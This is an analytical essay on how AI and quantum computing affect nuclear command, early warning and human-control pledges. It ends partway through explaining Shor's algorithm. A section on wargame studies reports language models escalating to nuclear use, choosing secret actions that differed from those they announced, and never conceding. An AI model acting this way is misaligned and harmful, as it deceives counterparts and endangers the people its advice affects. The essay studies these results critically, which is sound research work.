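No country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so every alarm of such an attack from an early-warning system has been false. Even a very accurate detector would have this problem. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that one in every million events a detector examines is a real attack. The detector recognises 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly raises an alarm for one harmless event in 1,000. In a million events there would be one real attack, which would set off the alarm 0.99 times on average, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real would therefore be:

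0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent

The general formula is:

P(attack, given an alarm) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In this formula, p is the share of events that are attacks, s is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm. Because p is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless f is tiny too. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000, about 99 per cent of alarms would still be false. Catching every attack instead of 99 per cent of them would barely change that figure.

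The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If a severe crisis raised the share of real attacks to one event in 1,000, an alarm from the original detector would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, but they cannot measure that share. A crisis also brings more troop movements, exercises and missile tests, which could increase the number of false alarms.

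In September 1983, a satellite system alerted Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, to a handful of American missiles. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack, reasoning that a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. He was using general knowledge about what an attack would probably look like, which the satellite system did not take into account.

AI could lower the false-alarm rate, but nobody can be sure by how much. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on data unlike the examples they learned from. No recordings of a nuclear missile attack exist, so developers have to use tests and simulations. A system that performs well in a laboratory may therefore do worse in a war. The SIPRI paper adds that software is much better at predicting where a missile will land, which is a matter of physics, than at inferring what the government that launched it intends.

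### Less time to decide

Speakers at an ICAN forum on 29 November 2026 warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

AI gives leaders more time to decide only if it saves more minutes than the faster pace of war takes away. If software identifies a missile in one minute instead of five, the president has four more minutes to think. But the rival is using AI as well, so its forces may find and attack targets faster, and commanders may fear that any pause will give it an advantage.

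How much AI adds to the nuclear danger depends on how a country deploys its weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that nearly all the warheads on high alert are Russian or American. Both countries can launch within minutes, before incoming missiles arrive. France has no policy of launching on warning. China and India normally store most of their warheads separately from their missiles, so they would need longer to launch and have more time to discover an error. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile could arrive very soon after a warning.

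In the United States, Russia and France, one leader can decide to use nuclear weapons, while China may require the approval of a collective body. Requiring more people to agree slows the decision, but any of them might notice that the evidence is weak.

Time pressure could also tempt governments to automate launch decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

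### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Armed forces have long dealt with it in systems such as the Patriot air-defence missile. Modern AI can make it worse, because even specialists often cannot explain why a system produced its answer.

An AI system can push someone towards an attack without recommending one. The SIPRI paper distinguishes software that describes a situation from software that predicts what will happen next and software that recommends a response. Even a description can mislead through its wording, layout or omissions. Fluent answers in ordinary language can also make a system seem more capable than it is. Even users who understand the software perfectly may not have time to check its conclusions.

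The illustrative detector shows how dangerous this bias could be. An officer told that the system recognises 99 per cent of attacks might conclude that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real, when the true figure is 0.1 per cent. Officers may also make the opposite error, ignoring alarms after hundreds of false ones and missing a real attack. A useful system would have to show its users how likely an attack is, as well as how often it recognises one.

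### Forged information and cyberattack

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI-generated disinformation could corrupt the information leaders need to end a crisis. Even if a fake video of a missile launch or a forged order to evacuate a capital fooled a government only briefly, that government might put its forces on alert, and its rival would then see a real alert.

Governments have long had to deal with false reports, and AI increases the danger by making forgeries easier to make and more convincing. It could also make direct messages between rivals less useful for correcting false reports, because leaders who know that voices and pictures are easy to fake may distrust a genuine message.

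Cyberattacks raise some of the same problems. An attacker could feed misleading data to a machine-learning system so that it misjudges a threat, steal the locations of important sites from it, or shut it down when commanders need it most. Shared equipment makes the consequences harder to control. The SIPRI paper gives the example of a cyberattack on a satellite system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may want only to disrupt a conventional operation, but the victim may think its nuclear deterrent is under attack.

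### Finding missiles and submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends largely on the ability to retaliate, which specialists call a second-strike capability. A country can risk waiting during a crisis if it knows enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. To make sure they do, governments put missiles on submarines and trucks that move around.

AI could make nuclear weapons easier to find by analyzing satellite images, radar signals and underwater sound far faster than people can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this could make preventive strikes more feasible. A government that feared such a strike would have a reason to fire its missiles before it lost them. It could decide to do so without a false alarm or a machine error, because it correctly judged that its missiles were vulnerable.

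Countries with small arsenals have the most to fear. Suppose, for illustration, that one country has 200 mobile missiles, another has 20, and an attacker can find and destroy 90 per cent of either force. The larger country would have 20 missiles left and the smaller one only two, which a missile defence system might stop. An attacker could be fairly confident of surviving retaliation from the smaller country but not from the larger.

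The SIPRI paper similarly concludes that large and varied existing arsenals will probably stay relatively secure in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, silo fields and air bases at the same time. The forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. China also seems to be expanding its arsenal partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which will probably become more autonomous. If so, better tracking would increase the number of warheads in the world even if nobody ever used it to attack.

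During its war with Russia, Ukraine has used drones with AI to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has not used them. The strikes show that a conventional attack on nuclear-related forces does not automatically cause nuclear escalation. They are weak evidence of how Russia would respond to a more serious attack, because they left its missiles and submarines intact.

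### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had several large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a separate game about a conflict between the United States and China, and found that the models' responses could be more aggressive.

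In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, with the players acting as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

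At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are for use on or near a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent of them, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No player chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. When one side took nuclear action, its opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. However, the deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

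All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a player chose it only once. To represent accidents, Payne gave nuclear actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was accidental. This rule turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, both already extreme, into all-out war. It illustrates how a limited strike could escalate by accident, but Payne assumed the frequency of accidents.

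The scoring also encouraged escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear strikes damaged both sides' forces, but the rules gave no direct weight to civilian deaths. The models' willingness to use nuclear weapons therefore reflects both the models themselves and the rules of the game.

A larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent,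 depending on the model.

Payne's result differs partly because it counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in 31 decisions would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent, which is about half of Payne's 95 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the storylines and the presence of an opponent who was also escalating.

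The more worrying result from Jensen and colleagues is that the models answered inconsistently. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

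The answers also varied by country. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the model was advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often an AI model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether a nuclear-armed country should destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that the country's leaders expected to win. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English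 raised the English rate to 93 per cent. Four other models recommended a launch in at least 83 per cent of runs in every scenario and language.

Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The results therefore do not show what the models would recommend if an official openly asked for advice on a real strike.

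### What the games can show about real command systems

These experiments can reveal faults that an armed force should look for before it relies on a language model. The results are a good reason not to treat a single answer as expert advice, or to assume that a model restrained in one test will be restrained in another. The experiments cannot show how likely a nuclear war is. There is no public evidence that any country uses a language model to advise its leader on a nuclear launch, and a military version would have its own instructions, data and safeguards. Developers have released newer models since these tests.

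More seriously, none of the three 2026 studies put a person between the model and the decision. A president might ignore reckless advice, or might follow it because it arrived quickly and sounded confident. A game between two machines cannot measure automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's advice. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

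Language models are more likely to influence nuclear decisions indirectly. Officials may use them to summarise intelligence or draft options. A leader would still make the final decision, but the options might include a nuclear threat because a model had added it.

### How AI could reduce the danger

The first argument for AI is that the officers it would assist get tired, misread screens and panic. Petrov correctly judged that the warning was false, but another officer might have reported an attack. Despite its warnings, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational, and that AI could strengthen cyber defences as well as attack them.

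AI could also provide a second opinion on a warning. Suppose the illustrative example included a second detector that was just as accurate as the first but made its errors independently. Both would raise a false alarm for only one event in a million, so an alarm from both would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real, compared with 0.1 per cent for an alarm from one. But if both detectors learned from the same simulations or used the same satellite, they might make the same mistake, and their agreement would create false confidence.

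Saalman summarises the work of some Chinese experts who have argued more broadly that AI can be a stabilising force. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that when nuclear-armed states distrust each other, better reconnaissance can give their leaders more credible information. It also suggested using AI to monitor nuclear facilities as part of disarmament, and argued that governments could protect their ability to retaliate by strengthening their missile silos. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and help check arsenals under arms control agreements.

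*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says that AI tools for early warning and communication could offset or even reverse the damage from disinformation if governments introduced them in time.

Several of these possible benefits come from the same abilities as the dangers. Software that counts a rival's mobile missiles to verify a treaty can also locate them for an attack. Better reconnaissance reassures a government about its rival's forces but makes the rival more anxious that those forces could be attacked. The benefits are therefore greatest where governments have agreed on what they may monitor and why, but such agreements are becoming rarer.

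### Whether the loss of treaties makes AI more dangerous

In his September remark, Guterres paired advancing technology with failing safeguards. The two are plausibly connected, because treaties used to supply facts that could correct a mistaken inference.

American software analyzing satellite images of a Russian missile base might indicate that Russia is preparing to add warheads to its missiles. When New START was fully working, analysts could have checked that finding against Russia's declared figures and its notices of missile movements, and inspectors could have visited the base and counted the warheads on a missile. None of this is possible now. Developers have also lost the declared figures as a way to test whether their software interprets images correctly.

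But all of this had ended by 2023, so the treaty's expiry changed little here. The data were also of limited use in an emergency, because an officer could not have used figures exchanged twice a year to tell whether a missile was in the air. The 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches, which survives, is much more relevant to a false alarm.

The expiry of New START mainly increases the dangers that develop slowly. Without reliable figures on the other side's forces, a government might not correct an error in its software for years, and could build more weapons than it needs as a result. The minutes after a warning of attack are about as dangerous as they were before. The treaty's expiry cannot have worsened American estimates of Chinese forces, because China was never a party to it.

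Some analysts see political choices as the larger danger. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* blames the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons after New START expired. It calls on Trump and Xi to begin talks on both nuclear risks and rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) says that the NPT Review Conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons.

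Politics and technology are hard to separate because new technology changes what governments think is safe. A country that believes its missiles are easy to find will be reluctant to take them off alert. But the analysts have a strong point that a misread signal is so dangerous because Russia and the United States chose to be able to launch within minutes. If their leaders could safely wait an hour, they would have time to identify most false alarms, whether raised by a person or a machine.

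## What human control over nuclear weapons requires

In April 2026, Guterres asked that humanity "never cedes control" over the use of nuclear weapons, but he did not define control. His June 2025 report on military AI was more specific. It urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. Few governments would openly argue that machines should decide, but they disagree about what else is needed for a decision to count as a human one.

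### Four possible standards

Human control could mean any of four things, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

- A person gives the final order to use nuclear weapons.
- A person can also stop any automated step before or after that order.
- The people involved also understand the information they act on and can question it.
- The armed forces use no AI at all in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

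"Human in the loop" usually means that a system cannot proceed until a person acts. Engineers say "on the loop" when the system proceeds unless a person stops it, which it will do even if that person freezes, faints or loses the telephone line. The power to stop a system is therefore a useful addition to the requirement for a human order, but a poor replacement for it.

Diplomats have discussed similar questions for more than a decade in talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human intervention. Some governments want "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues interpret as constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Others say that the right amount of human involvement depends on the circumstances. In 2025 a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", gained support, though India and Israel, both nuclear-armed, had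 reservations. The phrase would suit nuclear weapons badly because a warning of nuclear attack leaves very little time to respond. A government could argue that very little human judgment was appropriate in that context, even though an error there would do the most harm.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command post south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when its computers indicated that a satellite had detected one American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was false, although he could not yet be sure. He doubted the warning because it showed so few missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and had faults, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellite system had registered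 sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile exhaust.

The Petrov case shows a problem with the weakest standard, which requires only that a person give the final order. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so the Soviet Union could have replaced him with a computer and still complied. The computer would have reported a confirmed attack by five missiles, and the Soviet leader would then have made the decision himself, but on false information. It helped in 1983 that someone lower in the chain of command understood how the system could fail and had a second source to check it against.

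Petrov's importance is uncertain. The Russian government has since said that a single warning system could never have led to a launch, because the leadership would have needed confirmation from other systems. If so, the radars might have shown that the alarm was false without him. But this account also supports requiring informed judgment, since the safeguard it describes depends on several independent sources and people with time to compare them.

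The alarm is weaker evidence for a ban on AI. The Soviet satellite system contained no machine learning, and it failed anyway.

### Perimeter

In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the "dead hand". It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders before they could give an order. Former Soviet officers have described how it worked. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the general staff failed, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. By most accounts, the designers considered a version without the crew, but the leadership rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011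 that Perimeter still existed.

With the crew in place, Perimeter meets the weakest standard, because a person decides. It arguably also meets the requirement that people have the power to stop a launch, since the leaders can leave the system off and the crew can refuse. It does much worse on informed judgment, because the crew would know only what their instruments showed and that nobody was answering. They could not ask who had attacked or whether the war was already over.

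Perimeter would pass the strictest test on the list, a ban on AI in nuclear command, because its sensors and switching rules did not need AI. The version without a crew would not need it either. Such a ban is therefore not really the strongest form of human control. It forbids one technology, and a government could comply with it while connecting a seismometer to a launch switch.

Supporters of Perimeter argue that some automation after an attack gives people more control before one. A leader who trusts that retaliation will happen without him has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning and can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Anyone proposing a strict rule has to answer this argument, which has some force. But it depends on the sensors working in a crisis, when an accidental nuclear explosion and a communications failure might look like an attack. A country can also reassure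 its leader in other ways, such as keeping submarines at sea. Britain does this without automation. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. A person still makes the decision, but months or years earlier and without knowing anything about the war.

### A leader with a few minutes

Human control is most likely to fail because a leader approves whatever software recommends, not because a machine acts on its own or an attack kills the government. Suppose software reports an attack, lists three responses and recommends one, and a president with six minutes left approves it. The president has given the final order, but whether that adds any human judgment depends on how likely the president was to reject a bad recommendation.

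A president who rejects 90 per cent of mistaken recommendations to launch lets one in ten become an order. A president who is exhausted, hurried and inclined to trust the computer might reject only 10 per cent and let through nine in ten, even though both presidents are "in the loop". A second person helps only by judging independently. Two people who each independently caught half of the mistakes would together let through a quarter.

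Human control also depends on which options leaders are given. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that algorithms could devise the list of responses presented to leaders. If the software leaves out waiting or a non-nuclear response, the president chooses from a list that has already been narrowed. Kimball concludes that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but "clearly insufficient".

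### Banning some uses of AI

A complete ban on AI in nuclear command would remove the menu problem, but it is probably not achievable. Admiral Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it analyse and interpret large amounts of data. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as AI. Bruun and colleagues use it as a catch-all term for techniques that let computers solve complex problems that once needed human thought. Taken literally, this definition could include software that calculates where a missile will land, which armed forces have used for decades.

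Kimball suggests a ban on particular uses instead. AI could still help with early warning, but it would have to stay physically disconnected from the authority to launch. Armed forces could not use it to select targets for nuclear war plans or to revise those targets once nuclear weapons had been used. He also wants automatic "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use that a person had not approved. A machine that can only prevent a launch is much less dangerous than one that can start a launch, but a faulty firebreak could stop a president from carrying out a lawful order, which would worry commanders.

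These proposals are closer to what went right in 1983 than a general ban would be. They would keep the sensors and software but protect the points at which a person can question their output.

### What governments have promised

All five nuclear-weapon states have made some statement about human control, but they have promised different things. Kimball collected most of the wordings in the table. Those of the British statement of June 2022 and the Chinese white paper come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

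| Date | Who | Key words | What the words cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | the weapons, whatever AI is in the system |
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | "human control and involvement" | actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on use |
| 2024 | US Congress | "positive human actions" | carrying out the president's decisions |
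| November 2024 | United States, China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | the decision itself |
| November 2025 | China | "under human control" | "all relevant weapons systems" |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | nuclear weapons in general |
| 2026 | United States | a human "in the loop" | informing and carrying out the president's decisions |

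The joint statement of August 2022, which the three Western powers submitted to that year's NPT Review Conference, goes furthest. It covers actions that inform a decision, so it applies even to the officers who interpret warnings. A military that followed it could not have replaced Petrov with a computer. But "involvement" is a vague word, and the statement does not require the people involved to understand the software or have time to question it.

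In 2023 the US State Department put almost the same sentence into the first draft of a political declaration on military AI that it hoped other governments would join, but the published declaration leaves it out. The United States made its latest promise in its national report to the 2026 Review Conference. That promise refers to "a human" in the loop, which is narrower than control over all critical actions, but it applies "in all cases" and also covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

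Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on 16 November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement mattered mainly because China joined it and both governments published it. It covers only the decision, so it does not rule out automated warning and planning, or a president who approves whatever the system recommends. China's 2025 white paper covers weapons systems more widely and adds that humans should take "ultimate responsibility". Responsibility is a weaker idea than control because a government can assign it after an accident, and doing so after a nuclear war would be of little use.

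Russia's wording leaves the most room for automation. Russia promises that human judgment will play a "decisive role" and that the country's highest leaders will exercise strict oversight, but leaders who switch on Perimeter in a crisis could claim to have met both conditions.

The most recent agreement is also the least certain. After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that phrase is about AI in general. Bessent's version would go further than the 2024 agreement by covering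 conventional as well as nuclear weapons. But requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human "control", and an official's summary is much easier to disown than a sentence both governments have published.

None of these international statements is a treaty. The American law binds only the United States, and Congress could repeal it.

### The General Assembly's first resolution on the subject

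The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025. Mexico sponsored it. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and reproduces the operative text. The resolution has three main requests:

- Human control and oversight must continue over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI.
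- Nuclear-weapon states should publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and should voluntarily tell other governments how they put this into practice.
- Governments should work out common understandings and confidence-building measures in the existing disarmament forums.

Bruun and colleagues report that on the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Almost fifty of the governments that voted for it did not vote for the resolution on nuclear command.

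A government could want humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still oppose Mexico's resolution. The resolution covers whole command systems, meaning sensors, networks and software, while most national pledges cover only decisions and the actions closest to them. It also asks governments to publish how they operate their most secret equipment, though it lets them withhold anything that would harm national security. And it "demands" control, while the pledges only declare an intention, which implies that the Assembly may set terms for other countries' arsenals. A nuclear-weapon state that has already made its own pledge may see little to gain from accepting a version written by others.

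If "nuclear-weapon States" has its usual NPT meaning, the resolution's request to publish policies applies to only five countries and leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The opening demand is not limited to particular countries, so it covers all nine nuclear-armed countries. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

### The wording in the conference drafts

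The Review Conference's draft included human control from the start. The version that President Viet circulated on 6 May called for people to keep effective control over nuclear weapons at all times. It also listed the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, and interference with command systems, as risks to reduce, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association reported that week that many delegations supported the sentence on control, but several wanted it to refer specifically to decisions about using the weapons. Their request was reasonable, because a government can control its weapons in the sense of guarding and locking them while automating much of the process that leads to a launch.

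The revision of 13 May named artificial intelligence "in particular" among the emerging technologies that carried nuclear risks. The next revision, Rev. 2, called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". Rev. 3, on 21 May, removed that phrase. According to Elbahtimy, only a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" remained, in a list of voluntary steps. The final draft kept that reference.

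The original wording drew support from states that usually disagree about nuclear weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. South Korea relies on American nuclear protection, while Mexico belongs to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Cambodia argued that no government could delegate a decision on nuclear use to an automated system.

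Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary. That is hard to reconcile with its own report to the conference, in which it called human judgment in nuclear matters an "immutable constant". If Russia already follows the principle, the sentence would have required nothing new of it. Moscow may have feared that once the commitment was in an agreed document, other governments could ask about it at every later meeting.

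Accounts differ on whether Russia acted alone. Rauf says it was the only country to oppose the language in the earlier drafts. Sethi and Samudra name only Russia as objecting, but they also accuse the nuclear-armed states as a group of keeping the issue as a "bargaining chip" for future negotiations. Elbahtimy refers more vaguely to states reluctant to accept binding limits on military AI. Flatoff and Kimball found that all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to weaken the draft, but their finding concerns the number and role of nuclear weapons, not AI.

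The evidence is therefore good against Russia but thin against the other four. The charge that they were saving the issue as a bargaining chip is particularly doubtful, because the United States had published its own version of the principle in a report for the same conference. Washington apparently did not consider the sentence essential, since it was ready to accept the final draft without it.

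Rauf also dates the deletion to the final draft of 22 May, a day later than Elbahtimy does. Elbahtimy compared the wording of Rev. 2 and Rev. 3 on the day Rev. 3 appeared, so his date is probably right.

### What the prohibition treaty's members decided

The members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons took up the subject six months later, at their first review conference. In a declaration on 4 December 2026, they said that using AI and other new technologies for nuclear command or early warning could make nuclear weapons more dangerous. They asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that 75 member countries backed the declaration. Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, as did 46 observers.

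All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, so the declaration appeals to governments that were not there. ICAN's Melissa Parke argued that the conference had influenced them anyway, citing a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law expanding compensation for test victims. Those changes are real, but they concern harm from past tests and are little evidence of whether the same governments would accept advice on their command systems.

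The declaration shows that the wording Russia rejected in May still has wide support. It also preserves the demand for human control in a forum where no nuclear-armed state can remove it.

### Whether anyone could check

A pledge of human control is much harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Satellites cannot show whether a person or a program interprets a warning, and engineers can change software the day after an inspection. Governments are unlikely to let rivals study their command systems, because that knowledge would help the rivals attack them. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret throughout the cold war, so if it had signed a pledge in 1985, nobody outside would have known whether the system's bunker had a crew.

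Russia goes further and doubts that more openness would help at all. Its 2026 report to the NPT's members, quoted in *Messages from Moscow* by the newsletter strategicsimplicity, argues that automatically increasing transparency is no "fail-safe way to reduce strategic risks" and could have the opposite effect. That is a reasonable objection to publishing wiring diagrams, but a weak one to publishing a rule about who may decide, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

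The best reply to the verification objection is that this promise depends less on checking than most arms control does. A country can gain an advantage over one that keeps its word by secretly building extra missiles, but if it secretly lets a computer launch its missiles, it mainly endangers itself, and no leader wants to lose the power to decide. This reply fails when a government fears losing its chance to retaliate more than it fears an accident. That fear led to Perimeter, and better tools for finding missiles and leaders could revive it.

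Partial checks are possible. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to limit the risks. The experts could not confirm the answers, but they could compare them over time and ask about contradictions. Compliance might also be easier to demonstrate for a rule that keeps warning software physically separate from launch equipment than for a rule about how software behaves, because officials could show that no cable connects the two systems without revealing any code. The main nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put the principle of human control into practice.

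### Whether the pledge makes nuclear weapons respectable

Some opponents of nuclear weapons worry that promising to control them well implies that keeping them is acceptable. Parke told the prohibition treaty's conference that "there is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability", allAfrica reported. Mexico similarly complained at the NPT Review Conference in May that calls for dialogue among nuclear-armed states were not disarmament measures and might "idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons".

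The worry is fair, because a nuclear-weapon state can cite its pledge as proof of good behaviour when others ask why it has not disarmed. The five nuclear-weapon states have used risk-reduction measures in much the same way, and the final conference draft contained far more about dialogue than about cuts.

But Mexico sponsored the resolution on human control while rejecting the idea that nuclear weapons bring stability, which suggests an answer to the legitimacy objection. Each of the resolution's three main paragraphs includes the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", so the resolution treats human control as a temporary safeguard. The declaration by the prohibition treaty's members also called it "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines immediately. The objection is weak against governments that ask for both human control and disarmament,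 though it is strong against any that offer human control in place of disarmament.

### Whether people would show restraint

Human control also does not guarantee a wise decision. People ordered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A leader may threaten nuclear use to win a war, misjudge a rival or lose his temper. Kimball, who wants stronger rules on AI, accepts that the world is "already vulnerable to potentially irrational behavior" from the few people who can order a nuclear strike alone. A well-tested machine might even be less prone to rash decisions than a person.

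Supporters of human control can reply that they aim only to prevent nuclear wars that nobody intended. People and machines also fail differently. A frightened officer may make a mistake once, whereas a software fault repeats every time the same conditions occur, too fast for anyone to notice. A person can also refuse, as Petrov did, to act on an order or a warning that makes no sense, for reasons that nobody thought to write into the rules.

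This reply justifies keeping people in the process, but not relying on one hurried person. Kimball therefore combines his rules on AI with changes to nuclear policy. He wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to declare that the only purpose of their weapons is to deter a nuclear attack. The first change would probably do more for human control than any pledge so far, because it would give leaders time to check a warning.

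## What quantum computing could change

Guterres named quantum computing alongside AI as a source of "new dangers", but he did not explain how it affects nuclear weapons. The usual concern is that a large enough quantum computer could break some of the codes that keep messages secret and prove that software and orders are genuine. No such machine exists yet, but in 2026 AI systems began finding weaknesses in encryption without quantum computers.

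### Computing, sensing and communication

Writing on nuclear risk often groups three technologies together as "quantum". All three rely on the behaviour of atoms, electrons or single particles of light, but they do different jobs, and progress in one is weak evidence of progress in another.

A quantum computer solves certain mathematical problems far faster than an ordinary one. A quantum sensor measures magnetic fields, gravity or motion very precisely, and some analysts fear that such sensors could find submarines. Quantum communication sends information on particles of light, mainly so that two people can agree on a secret key. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, which allows the two people to detect the eavesdropping.

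Quantum communication protects messages, so it is the least likely of the three to add to the nuclear danger. Its military use is also limited because it needs an optical fibre or a clear line of sight, which rules out deeply submerged submarines, and because users need another way to confirm who is at the other end.

### How a quantum computer would find the key

Users of a symmetric cipher encrypt and decrypt messages with the same secret key, which they must share beforehand. Public-key encryption removes that need. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. The owner can also use the private key to sign a document or software, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

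In RSA, a widely used public-key system, the public key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, the large number is 2,048 binary digits long, or about 617 decimal digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the best attack with ordinary computers at about 2¹¹² operations, or roughly 5 followed by 33 zeros.

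In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do this much faster. His algorithm looks for a repeating pattern, whose length then reveals the primes. The number 15 shows how this works. Take a base, here 7, raise it to successive powers, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15:

- 7¹ = 7, remainder 7
- 7² = 49, remainder 4
- 7³ = 343, remainder 13
- 7⁴ = 2,401, remainder 1

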